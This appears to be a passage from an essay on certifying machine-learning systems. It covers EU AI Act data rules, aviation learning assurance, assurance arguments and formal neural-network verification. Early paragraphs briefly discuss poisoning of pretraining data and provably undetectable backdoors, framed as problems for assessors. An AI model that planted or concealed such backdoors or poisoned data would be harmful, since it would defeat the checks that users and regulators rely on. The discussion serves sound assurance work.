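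Checking where training data came from is often a better defence than reading it. If all 10,000 fruit photographs come from the manufacturer's own shops, an assessor can ask who had access to them. Nobody can do that for text from the open web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that Wikipedia, the target of some earlier poisoning research, supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training collection, so vetting only the best-known sources would leave nearly everything else unchecked. Some defences work on the finished model and need only a small set of clean examples, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for one special kind of backdoor, even full access to the training data and the parameters does not help.

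### What Article 10 requires

The EU AI Act makes data quality a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, covers training, validation and test data, but only test data for systems that do not learn from data.

Providers must manage their data in a way that suits the system's purpose. This includes addressing the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, and what the data are supposed to measure. Providers must also assess whether they have enough suitable data, look for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, take measures against those biases, and identify any gaps that would prevent compliance.

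The datasets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and as complete as possible for the intended purpose. They must take account of the place and setting where people will use the system. A provider can combine several datasets to meet these criteria.

Article 10 sets no numerical requirements, such as what share of labels may be wrong or how many examples a group needs, and there are still no agreed measures for such things. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) notes that poisoning comes under Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The draft data standard has parts on poisoned data and poisoned labels, but they refer readers to the separate work on cybersecurity.

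### Does a representative training set guarantee anything?

Nessler and colleagues call rules about the training set a fallacy. They accept that the training set is essential to a good model, but they deny that a representative one makes the model fair or accurate, because training examples do not influence the result equally. Training picks up complicated correlations between examples, and some algorithms deliberately give certain examples more weight. Only testing the finished model for discrimination can show whether it discriminates.

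Nessler and colleagues add that a good training set is often unrepresentative by design. If 1% of sales take place in evening light, a representative sample of 8,000 photographs contains about 80 from the evening. A developer who raises that number to 1,600 makes the dataset less representative but will probably get a better recogniser. Developers may also add artificial examples unlike anything the system will meet. Nessler and colleagues call a law that restricts these choices "at best futile and at worst counterproductive".

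Ashmore and colleagues want assessors to examine the data, but they agree about the facts. They recommend adding examples of rare classes and describe how highly unlikely inputs can improve a dataset. If "sufficiently representative" required a training set to have the same proportions as the real world, Article 10 would sometimes make products worse. Nessler and colleagues were writing about a draft, but the final text does not settle the question. Because it ties the criterion to the intended purpose, it can be read more sensibly as requiring every condition that matters to appear often enough for the model to learn it.

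Nessler and colleagues want a stricter rule for test data than the law provides. They consider the phrase "sufficiently representative" meaningless without the random sampling they propose. The distribution-shift example supports them, since the 1.95% figure was useful only to someone who knew which mixture of cases it described.

Their argument is weaker as a reason to ignore the data entirely. Their method depends on keeping the test examples out of training, and a test score cannot show whether the developer did so. A laboratory can avoid most of this problem by collecting new photographs after training, but if it relies on the developer's test set, someone has to compare that set with the training data.

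Inspection can also help a laboratory choose which rare conditions to sample more heavily. An inspector who finds no evening photographs in the training data has a reason to collect extra ones for the test. Testing the system on those photographs then shows whether the gap matters.

Inspecting the training data cannot show how a particular model behaves. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on the same data, and the classifiers differed in ways that no examination of that data could have revealed. A faulty dataset also doesn't prove that a model is bad, since training may have produced a good model despite the faults. Faults in the data are still a good reason to test further, or to withhold approval until someone has. Nessler and colleagues are right that clean data are not a sufficient reason to approve a model.

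### Getting access to the data

Point 4.3 of the annex on the European Commission's *Annex 7* page gives a notified body full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant, but only as far as its tasks require. The amending regulation, in the Council of the EU's text (2026), applies the same point to high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already cover, such as medical devices. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, calls for access to manufacturers' data in its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and also for independent, well-documented datasets for additional tests where necessary.

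Outsiders see much less of the training data. Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have to publish a summary of their training content, and *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) proposes ways to score the clarity, correctness and consistency of these summaries. But a summary can't be used to check labels. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds that checking whether data are representative requires access to at least part of the dataset, and that a full quality check often requires more access than existing rules provide.

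A company that builds a high-risk system on somebody else's model may never have seen the training data. In certain cases, the amended Act requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, information about known limitations, and access for testing, a list that does not mention the training data.

Assessors can measure common faults in even a very large dataset by checking a random sample. Checking 1,000 randomly chosen labels is enough to estimate an error rate of 6% to within about 1.5 percentage points, whether the dataset contains ten thousand examples or ten billion. Sampling fails only for rare faults, such as the 250 planted documents.

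Trade secrets and privacy can make developers unwilling or unable to hand over copies of their training data. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes a recital of the Act that encourages technology that brings algorithms to the data. The recital is about training, but an assessor could likewise send a checking program to the developer's servers and receive only the counts of duplicates, gaps and suspicious labels. The assessor would have to trust that the program ran on the real dataset.

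Checking a recruitment system for ethnic discrimination requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Deleting that field from the training data does not solve the problem, because, as Adel and colleagues note, a model can often infer race from a person's address. The Act permits providers to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this permission from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

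The conditions are strict. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the provider must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The old paragraph, which Davenport reproduces, also barred other parties from accessing the data, and the recitals of the new regulation keep the old safeguards. Taken literally, that bar could prevent a notified body from examining the data that a provider used to look for discrimination.

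An assessor needs to know that the developer trained the model only on the dataset it presented. A checksum recorded before training can prove that nobody has changed the files since, but not that the training program used them. For a small model, the assessor can repeat the training with the same random seed, software and hardware, using routines that add numbers in a fixed order, and compare the resulting parameters with those of the developer's model.

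Repeating the whole training of a large model would cost too much. The developer could instead save the parameters at regular intervals, and the assessor could repeat some randomly chosen stretches of training between saves. If the developer had used undeclared data in 5% of the stretches, 59 checks would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. If all the undeclared data were in one stretch out of 1,000, 59 checks would give only about a 6% chance of finding it.

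Another approach is to test the finished model. Models are often more confident about examples they trained on, so unusual confidence about a particular photograph suggests that it was in the training data, though ordinary confidence does not prove that it was absent. The assessor could also ask the developer whether the photograph was in the dataset, but *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* points out that verifying the answer requires access to the training data.

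## What does examining the design and the training process add?

Tests cannot show that a flight-control program fails as rarely as once in a billion hours, so aviation authorities approve software largely on how its makers built it. The main standard, DO-178C, sets objectives for planning, requirements, design, coding and checking, but does not require anyone to measure a failure rate. It applies the objectives more strictly the more harm a failure could do, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level D, where the effects would be minor.

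### From requirement to code and back

Suppose a warning system has to alert pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. The high-level requirement might be to sound an alarm if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not locked down. Engineers break this down into low-level requirements, such as which altitude sensor the program reads and how often. A programmer writes code for each one, and a tester derives test cases from the requirements, such as 499 and 501 feet with the gear up. The developers also record which lines of code implement each requirement and which tests check it.

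A reviewer can follow these links forward to check that programmers have implemented every requirement, and back to check that every line of code serves one. Tracing back can reveal rare, hidden behaviour that random tests would probably miss, such as a line that silences the alarm on one particular date. The reviewer would find no requirement for that line.

In a neural network that recognises runways, this chain breaks at the parameters. The code that does the multiplying and adding is ordinary software, and engineers can trace it to a description of the network. But the network recognises runways because of its parameters, which the training program adjusted together to reduce a single average penalty. No parameter corresponds to the requirement "recognise a wet runway", and changing one slightly can alter the output for almost every image. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by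 SAE International and EUROCAE, which are drafting an aviation standard for machine learning, similarly describes a low-level design that a machine develops and that nobody can trace directly to functional needs.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, calls its replacement "learning assurance". Its concept paper of March 2024 defines this as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements and cope with new and disturbed inputs. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with design on the way down and verification on the way up. Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021) shows how a second V, for data and training, turns this into a W. For a camera system that helps pilots land, the steps would be roughly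 these:

1. The developer captures the requirements and defines the operational design domain, the conditions for which the model is designed. These are ranges of parameters such as altitude, brightness and camera blur, and one range may depend on another. Specialists review whether the ranges are correct and complete.
2. The developer collects, labels and checks the data, and divides them into training, validation and test sets.
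3. Before training starts, the developer writes down the type of model, the learning algorithm, the penalty function, the method of choosing the first parameters, and the performance expected on each dataset. The developer also confirms that the model cannot go on learning in use.
4. The developer trains the model, keeps the records, and shows that the training is reproducible. If engineers later shrink the model to fit the aircraft's hardware, they assess how this affects its behaviour.
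5. The developer runs the trained model on the test data and on further tests derived from the requirements. Some of these add sensor noise or bad weather. The developer also analyses how much the result of training depends on individual training examples and on the random start.
6. Engineers transfer the model to the aircraft's hardware and verify it again there.
7. After an independent check of the data and the learning process, the work returns to conventional methods, and engineers verify the requirements for the component and then for the whole system.

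Much of this process is testing, and its fifth and sixth steps would fit easily into the programme of Nessler and colleagues. The other steps matter partly because they help an assessor interpret the test results. EASA warns that a developer who improves a model after seeing its test results may have to create a new test set. An assessor can count such improvements from a complete development record, but not from a test score. Likewise, a score measured on the training computers applies to the model in the aircraft only if moving the model there left its behaviour unchanged.

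Varying the random start can help a laboratory decide what to test, even though the certificate will cover only one set of parameters. D'Amour and colleagues found that versions of a model that score equally well on ordinary test data can behave differently elsewhere. If a developer trains a runway model five times and the five versions disagree mostly about images taken at dusk, the requirements and data have probably left behaviour at dusk to chance. The laboratory would then know to collect more test images taken at dusk.

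### A guarantee that still needs tests

One of EASA's objectives is mathematical. The developer should give a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error rate on its training data and its error rate in use. Statistical learning theory provides such bounds. In one form that EASA gives, the gap is smaller than

√((*d* · ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here *n* is the number of training examples, drawn independently from the conditions of use. The number *d*, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family contains a model for every possible combination of yes/no labels.

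For *n* = 8,000, δ = 0.05 and *d* = 1,000, which is small for a neural network, the bound is 59 percentage points. Within this bound, a model with no errors on its training data could be wrong more than half the time in use. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 124 million training examples.

EASA accepts that bounds of this kind are often too loose for large models unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. In the meantime, it points developers to bounds calculated from a large separate test set, which do not depend on the model's complexity. Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 15,000 independent test images are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one. For large networks, then, developers can meet this learning-assurance objective only by statistical testing.

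### Where the rules stand

Under this guidance, EASA initially accepts supervised learning only in components below levels A and B, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples, only at level D. EASA says this is because operational experience is still limited and there is no accepted way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises the same gap from the developer's side, saying that EASA sets objectives but provides no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them.

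The guidance is slowly turning into rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not answered them by September. A second proposal would adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a draft of its next concept paper in June. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and operations in which the human user may not be present.

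The joint standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. The EUROCAE working group's web page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and worked cases are due in mid-2027. The 2025 draft covered only supervised models that do not change in use, up to level C. For air traffic management software, the draft went one level further than EASA's 2024 guidance.

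The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual products instead. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes its first trial, a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, and the function is at level D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins submitted test results and a description of the network, its training data and its training process, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could demonstrate compliance. This case is unusually easy because the old algorithm, if it can supply the right answers, gives the developer a test oracle for as many inputs as it likes. Nobody has such an oracle for photographs of runways.

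The FAA also has reservations about the draft joint standard, which it thinks concentrates on the development process at the expense of the deployed product. It wants applicants to set requirements for characteristics such as the expected error, the statistical confidence in it, and how sensitive the output is to small changes in input, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. So a leading regulator wants more direct evidence about the finished model, even in the industry that relies most on process evidence.

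### Data, process and model

Outside aviation, Anisetti and colleagues have worked out how a certificate could cover both the model and the way it came about. They start from the conventional certification scheme, which they write as a tuple of three elements:

(*p*, *ToC*, *E*)

Here *p* is the property to certify, *ToC* is the target of certification, and *E* is the method of collecting evidence. For an online bank, the property might be confidentiality, the target might be the bank's web application, and the method might be trying to read other customers' data.

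Anisetti and colleagues identify four challenges in certifying machine-learning systems. First, a system may not behave deterministically. Second, the properties to be certified lack agreed definitions. Third, conventional schemes gather evidence by testing an application's interfaces and ignore the data from which a model learned. The researchers compare examining this data to evaluating a programmer's experience and skills. Fourth, an application can contain several learned components, each with its own chain of data collection and processing, so one certificate has to build on others.

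Anisetti and colleagues address the first three challenges by filling in the tuple three times, once for the training data, once for the training process, and once for the model in operation. Each tuple has its own property, target and evidence, and the definition of each property includes the method of checking it. They leave the fourth challenge to future work.

They try the scheme on a deep-learning model that looks for malware in a computer's performance measurements. The model was trained on a mixture of real and synthetic measurements. They want to certify that it is robust against attackers who alter those measurements to hide what their software is doing.

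| Factor | Property | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | No poisoned samples in the training set | A program that flags suspicious samples found none | Pass |
| Process | Training uses randomised smoothing and adversarial training | Inspection of the training code and saved versions of the model found neither | Fail |
| Model | Recall above 0.95 on adversarial samples | Recall was 0 | Fail |

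Adversarial training adds deliberately altered samples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Randomised smoothing uses random variation so that a few manipulated samples have less influence on the result. Recall is the share of malicious samples that the detector recognises, so a recall of 0 means that it classified every adversarial sample as harmless.

### Would the model test have been enough?

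Testing alone was enough to reject this detector, because no finding about its data or training could have made a recall of 0 acceptable. The test could also have been small. If the detector's true recall were 0.95, it would have about a one in three million chance of missing five independent adversarial samples in a row.

Anisetti and colleagues anticipate the objection. They reply that the three results together help users understand why the system lacks the property, and that the failure of the process explains the failure of the model. This is plausible because adversarial training is a known defence, but two failures in one system do not prove that one caused the other. Retraining the detector with both techniques and repeating the attacks would show whether their absence was the cause. Such an explanation is also more useful to a developer repairing the detector than to an assessor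 deciding whether to approve it.

The process result would have mattered more if the model had passed. Detecting 59 adversarial samples out of 59 would support the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that recall is above 0.95, but only for attacks like those in the test. A stronger attack might still succeed. An assessor who knew that nobody had hardened the model would have good reason to test it against stronger attacks before issuing a certificate.

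A process check can also reject a good model. The detector's process property names two techniques, so a developer who used a different and better defence would fail the check. Design standards usually have this drawback. Anisetti and colleagues give an example of a system with a property that nobody built in. Some privacy attacks use a model's detailed predictions to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. These attacks fail if the application shows users only the final label, even though the training process included no protection against them.

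Anisetti and colleagues allow either a separate certificate for each factor that passes or one certificate that merges the three results by rules set in advance. Under the first option, this detector could receive a certificate for the robustness of its data against attacks, although it missed every attack in the test. A buyer could easily misread such a certificate. A merging rule should at least require a pass on the model test for any certificate.

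### Fitting the evidence together

An assurance argument shows how one piece of evidence depends on another, which three separate verdicts do not. It consists of claims about the system, evidence that supports them, and an explanation of why the evidence is sufficient. The developer starts with a general claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) proposes such arguments as the basis for notified bodies to approve AI safety components in machinery.

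Imagine a cutting machine that stops when a camera detects a person nearby. The general claim is that the machine is acceptably safe for people in a particular factory hall. It could rest on five narrower claims:

- The model misses a person in fewer than one in 1,000 images from halls like this one. The evidence is a test on 2,995 random images without a miss.
- The developer kept those images out of training. The evidence is the development record and a search for duplicates.
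- This hall resembles the halls in the test. The evidence is a survey of its lighting and of the workers' clothing.
- The machine runs the model that the laboratory tested. The evidence is a matching checksum and a repeat of some tests on the machine's own hardware.
- A single missed image does not put anyone in danger. The evidence is the time a person needs to reach the blade, and a test of how often the model misses the same person several times in a row.

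Only the first claim gives a failure rate for the model. The next three are the conditions under which that rate applies to this machine, and checking them requires inspecting the data, the site and the development process. If the second claim is false, the 2,995 correct answers lose most of their value as evidence. Process evidence has a more definite purpose in this arrangement than in a separate process certificate.

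It also shows how doubts accumulate. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the five claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. A long argument can therefore give rather weak support to its conclusion even when the evidence for each claim is fairly good.

Locherer and colleagues want arguments that a notified body can check efficiently. They call for rigorous reasoning and claims precise enough to measure. They also want the assessor to be able to understand the model and its assumptions, which favours simple models and small networks, and they want developers to reuse tools and methods that others have already examined. An assessor could then scrutinise individual claims, in their words, "without cumbersome complete system testing". That could save work on claims about tools and procedures, but checking the claim about the error rate would still require thousands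 of images.

Like Nessler and colleagues, they warn that a model could memorise the items in a fixed test catalogue, such as the black cylinder that testers of safety sensors may use. They suggest that certification authorities could create representative datasets that developers have not seen, and that assessors could supervise projects closely during development.

The argument also has to remain valid after approval. Locherer and colleagues propose safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds in use. For a person detector, an indicator might raise an alarm after five misses in successive images. If the model missed 1% of images independently, five in a row would happen about once in ten billion sequences. Seeing it even once would suggest that the misses are not independent, perhaps because the model fails to recognise a certain kind of jacket, and the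 fifth claim above would need to be re-examined. A detector cannot report people it has missed, so the factory would need a second sensor or somebody to review the recordings.

All this costs money, and Locherer and colleagues expect that smaller companies might struggle to set up the necessary tools and processes. They also note that customers may be unable or unwilling to install the monitoring. They support assurance arguments by comparing the arguments' characteristics with the demands of EU law. The comparison shows that such arguments fit the law well, but it does not show that assessors who use them reach better verdicts. An argument can persuade people while leaving out an important claim, so assessors should also look for the strongest case against it. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case did this by writing a counter-case.

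### Does a good process predict a good model?

EASA (2026) was right about causes when it told a conference of aviation authorities that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it, but an assessor can measure the behaviour without knowing that process. For example, a laboratory can estimate a frozen model's error rate on random inputs without knowing who trained it or how. Process evidence would reduce the need for such tests only if good processes reliably led to good models.

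Evidence about the development process can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose every model is either good, failing on one input in 10,000, or bad, failing on one in 100. An assessor who initially thinks a model is equally likely to be good or bad needs 462 tests without a failure to become 99% sure that it is good. If the development process justifies starting with 90% confidence that the model is good, 241 tests are enough, about half as many.

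The natural source for the 90% figure, though, would be a record of earlier models built in the same way, nine-tenths of which turned out to be good, and someone would have had to test those models to establish that. Littlewood and Strigini found even a perfect record of this kind too weak to support claims of ultra-high reliability for conventional software.

The malware detector cannot provide such a record, because it is a single system that failed on both process and model. D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers all came from one process, and they are evidence against relying on the process alone. Aviation's experience with DO-178C is much longer, but it concerns code that engineers can trace to requirements, and the same projects also involve extensive testing. It therefore cannot show how much of the benefit came from the process, or whether a similar process would work as well for learned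 models.

EASA describes experience with learned models in aircraft as limited so far. Better evidence would come from training many models for the same task, some under the learning-assurance objectives and some without them, and comparing their error rates on new test data. Authorities could also record which objectives each approved system met and how often it later failed, but serious failures at levels C and D, where approvals are starting, may be too rare to show a difference for years.

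## Can mathematical proof take the place of tests?

Where failures are too rare to count, a proof might still rule them out, because it covers every input in a region and not only those a laboratory tried. To verify a neural network *f* formally means to prove a statement of this form:

for every input *x* in the region *R*, the output *f*(*x*) has the property *P*

Someone has to write the set of inputs, *R*, and the property required of the outputs, *P*, as formulas. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), VNN-LIB is a formal language for this, and more than a dozen verification programs exist. A verifier looks for an input in *R* whose output violates *P*. It finds one, called a counterexample, shows that none exists, or runs out of time.

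A common choice of property is local robustness. In the definition that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) give in *Reluplex*, a network is δ-locally robust at an input *x* if

label(*x*′) = label(*x*) for every *x*′ with max |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ δ

If *x* is a photograph of an apple and the *x*ᵢ are its pixel values, a recogniser is robust at *x* when changing each pixel value by δ or less cannot change the label. A proof of robustness rules out every adversarial example within that range, which a failed search for one cannot do. It does not show that the label is right, because a recogniser that calls the apple a pear can still be robust at that photograph.

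### Passing intervals through two neurons

The most common kind of neuron in these proofs, called a ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A worked example by Katz and colleagues has one input *x*, two such neurons and one output *y*:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*),  *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*),  *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Suppose *x* can be anything from −1 to 1, and the requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method passes the whole interval through the network one step at a time. Both *x* and −*x* lie in [−1, 1], so *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie in [0, 1], and their sum lies in [0, 2]. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the method cannot prove that the requirement is met.

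The requirement does hold, because *y* is the absolute value of *x* and never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because the calculation treats *h*₁ and *h*₂ as if both could be 1 at once, although both depend on the same *x*. In a deeper network, the looseness in one layer's bounds carries into the next and can grow.

Splitting the region removes the slack. If *x* is between −1 and 0, *h*₁ is 0 and *y* lies in [0, 1]. *y* also lies in [0, 1] if *x* is between 0 and 1, so the two halves together prove the requirement. But each neuron that could be on or off may need its own split, and 300 such neurons could require 2³⁰⁰ cases. Verifiers avoid most of these cases by showing that many neurons are always on or always off within the region.

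Better bounds also reduce the number of splits. Some verifiers use straight-line functions of *x* as bounds instead of intervals. For *x* between −1 and 1, *h*₁ is at most (1 + *x*)/2 and *h*₂ is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these bounds cancels *x* and gives an upper bound on *y* of exactly 1.

### From collision avoidance to the 2026 competition

Katz and colleagues applied their verifier, Reluplex, to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system's advice originally came from a table of more than 2 GB. Engineers replaced the table with 45 neural networks of 300 neurons each, which together needed less than 3 MB of memory. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of encounters could rule out faults in the networks between the tested points.

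Each network has only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so engineers could write requirements as ranges of numbers. Reluplex proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead in the specified way. In another case it found an input on which a network contradicted the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Proving one property for 41 networks took about four and a half days of computing, and the program ran out of time on the other four.

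Verifiers have become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 collision-avoidance problems, with a limit of about two minutes for each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses straight-line bounds and splitting. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The best results on some of the tasks were:

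| Task | Parameters in the network | Problems | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Objects in ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% |
| Smaller photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| German traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80%, all by counterexample |

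The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, because some of the 18 problems for the largest network allow changes to only one pixel. The percentages also do not estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a typical product, because the organisers of several tasks had removed the easy cases. The traffic-sign result is still unfavourable for those networks, since no tool proved any of the 45 properties.

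Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, remain hard to verify. The competition used two image-recognising transformers that researchers had cut down to about 70,000 parameters each, a tiny fraction of a large language model's size. The winner proved 123 of 200 properties.

Another tool, Act, reported proofs of all 200. The organisers could not easily check the additional 77. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the organisers accepted a claimed proof unless another tool produced a valid counterexample. The designers of this task had also removed most images with known adversarial examples, so a tool that wrongly reported a proof was unlikely to be caught. In the main track, the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. An assessor who relies on a proof must therefore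 trust the verifier, unless the verifier also writes out its proof for a separate program to check. Ladner and colleagues want to require this in the longer term.

### A certificate from random noise

These verifiers have to follow the arithmetic inside the network. Randomised smoothing, one of the defences missing from the malware detector, can give a guarantee using only the network's answers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier, *g*, from any classifier *f*. For each photograph, *g* returns the label that *f* is most likely to give when random noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value.

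Let *p* be the probability that *f* gives a noisy copy the most likely label, and suppose *p* is above one half. Then no change to the photograph smaller than

σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can change *g*'s label. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For *p* = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the guaranteed radius is about 1.16.

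The formula comes from the worst case, in which *f* switches labels at a flat boundary and the attacker moves the photograph straight towards it. If 99% of the noisy copies are on the near side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away. The attacker has to move the photograph that far before half the copies cross over and *g* can change its label.

The theorem holds for networks of any size, and even for an *f* that gives random answers. But nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so the laboratory has to estimate it by sampling, and the guarantee is statistical. By the zero-failure formula, if 299 noisy copies all receive a label chosen beforehand, the laboratory can be 95% confident that *p* is above 0.99. Showing that *p* is above 0.999 takes 2,995 copies, about ten times as many, and increases the radius by only a third, to about 1.55.

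The noise also reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues built a smoothed classifier that was right on 67% of ImageNet photographs, and on 49% it was right with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5. Their best classifier for a radius of 3 was right on 44%, and on 12% it was right with a guaranteed radius of at least 3.

A radius of 1 covers changing 100 pixel values by 25 steps out of 255, or 1,000 values by 8. A photograph at the usual ImageNet resolution has 150,528 values. Brightening all of them by a single step is a change of size √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52, which is outside the radius of 1.16. The classifier's prediction will probably stay the same after such a change, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

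The certificate also applies only to *g*, so a manufacturer who wants to use it has to sell a scale that runs the recogniser on many noisy copies of every photograph. The certificate does not cover a scale that runs *f* once to save time.

### What the formula leaves out

Nobody can prove that a network recognises every pedestrian, because nobody can write a formula for "pedestrian". Collision avoidance is easier to specify because its inputs are physical quantities, but even there a formula can be wrong. One property Katz and colleagues checked was that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The property failed on 35 networks, but the developers then decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. None of the proofs showed that an aircraft following the advice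 would avoid a collision.

A second network can make up for the missing formula by generating the pictures. In one of the competition's tasks, a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another network estimates that distance from the picture. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. It has five inputs, the distance and four numbers that vary the scene, instead of thousands of pixels. The best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems, 8 with a proof and 12 with a counterexample. But each proof covers only vehicles as the generator draws them, and checking whether they look like vehicles on a road requires comparing them with real photographs.

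Local robustness can be specified without defining an apple, because a labelled photograph takes the place of the definition. However, each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one chosen photograph. If the next customer puts the same apple a little further to the left on the scale, many pixel values change by more than δ, and the proof does not cover the new photograph.

Katz and colleagues also defined a global version, in which inputs that differ by at most δ must produce outputs that differ by at most ε, anywhere in the input range. This would limit how much the output can change between test points, which is the assumption that lets a laboratory test a shop scale at only a few loads. They could prove it only for small networks. It would also help much less with photographs than with loads, because photographs have so many inputs. Ten test values for each of five inputs make 100,000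 combinations, which a computer can test quickly, but even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, which would make 10^3072 combinations.

Researchers therefore usually combine proofs with a test set. They try to prove local robustness for each photograph and report the certified accuracy, which is the share of photographs that the network labels correctly and for which robustness is proved. In results from Ladner and colleagues, a network trained to make such proofs easier labelled 83.5% of 10,000 small photographs correctly. Its certified accuracy was 66.0% for changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in every pixel value, and the verifier ran out of time on another 6.6% of the photographs. A wider network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but its certified accuracy was 60.3%, partly because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3%.

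Certified accuracy is still a percentage measured on a sample. It is informative about a product only if the photographs come from the product's application domain, so the proofs make each test more informative but don't remove the need to sample. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) take a similar position in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. They think a perfect learned component is unlikely to exist for real-world tasks, and propose proving statistical guarantees instead.

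### Proofs about a different machine

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the product computes with rounded ones. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), existing sound verifiers give guarantees about the full-precision model rather than the rounded version the product runs. The verifier Reluplex also uses rounded arithmetic in its own calculations for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding errors do not guarantee a correct verdict.

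Rounding matters most when an output lies close to the limit. The competition's organisers had to fix the software version and the type of processor on which they checked counterexamples, because a borderline counterexample can be valid on one machine and not on another. An assessor can reduce the problem by asking for a margin. If the requirement is that *y* stays below 1.5 and the proof shows that it stays below 1.4, rounding errors of less than 0.1 don't affect the conclusion, but somebody has to show that the errors are that small.

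The more thorough solution is to verify the program that the product will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of C code, from single neurons to whole networks, for testing verifiers designed to do this. The correct verdict for each is known, so an assessor could also use such a collection to check how often a verifier is wrong.

### Do AI-written proofs change this?

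AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of major mathematical results in 2026, and proof is becoming much easier, which helps where effort was the obstacle. For example, two researchers built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck came second in the competition and solved 3,108 problems in the main track, with no answers that the organisers counted as wrong.

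Unlike a mathematical conjecture, however, "the recogniser knows an apple when it sees one" is not a precise statement. An AI system can propose formulas for it, but someone still has to judge whether they express what the shop wants, and that takes just as much work when proofs are easier to produce. The 35 networks that failed an unsuitable requirement show how easily this judgement can go wrong.

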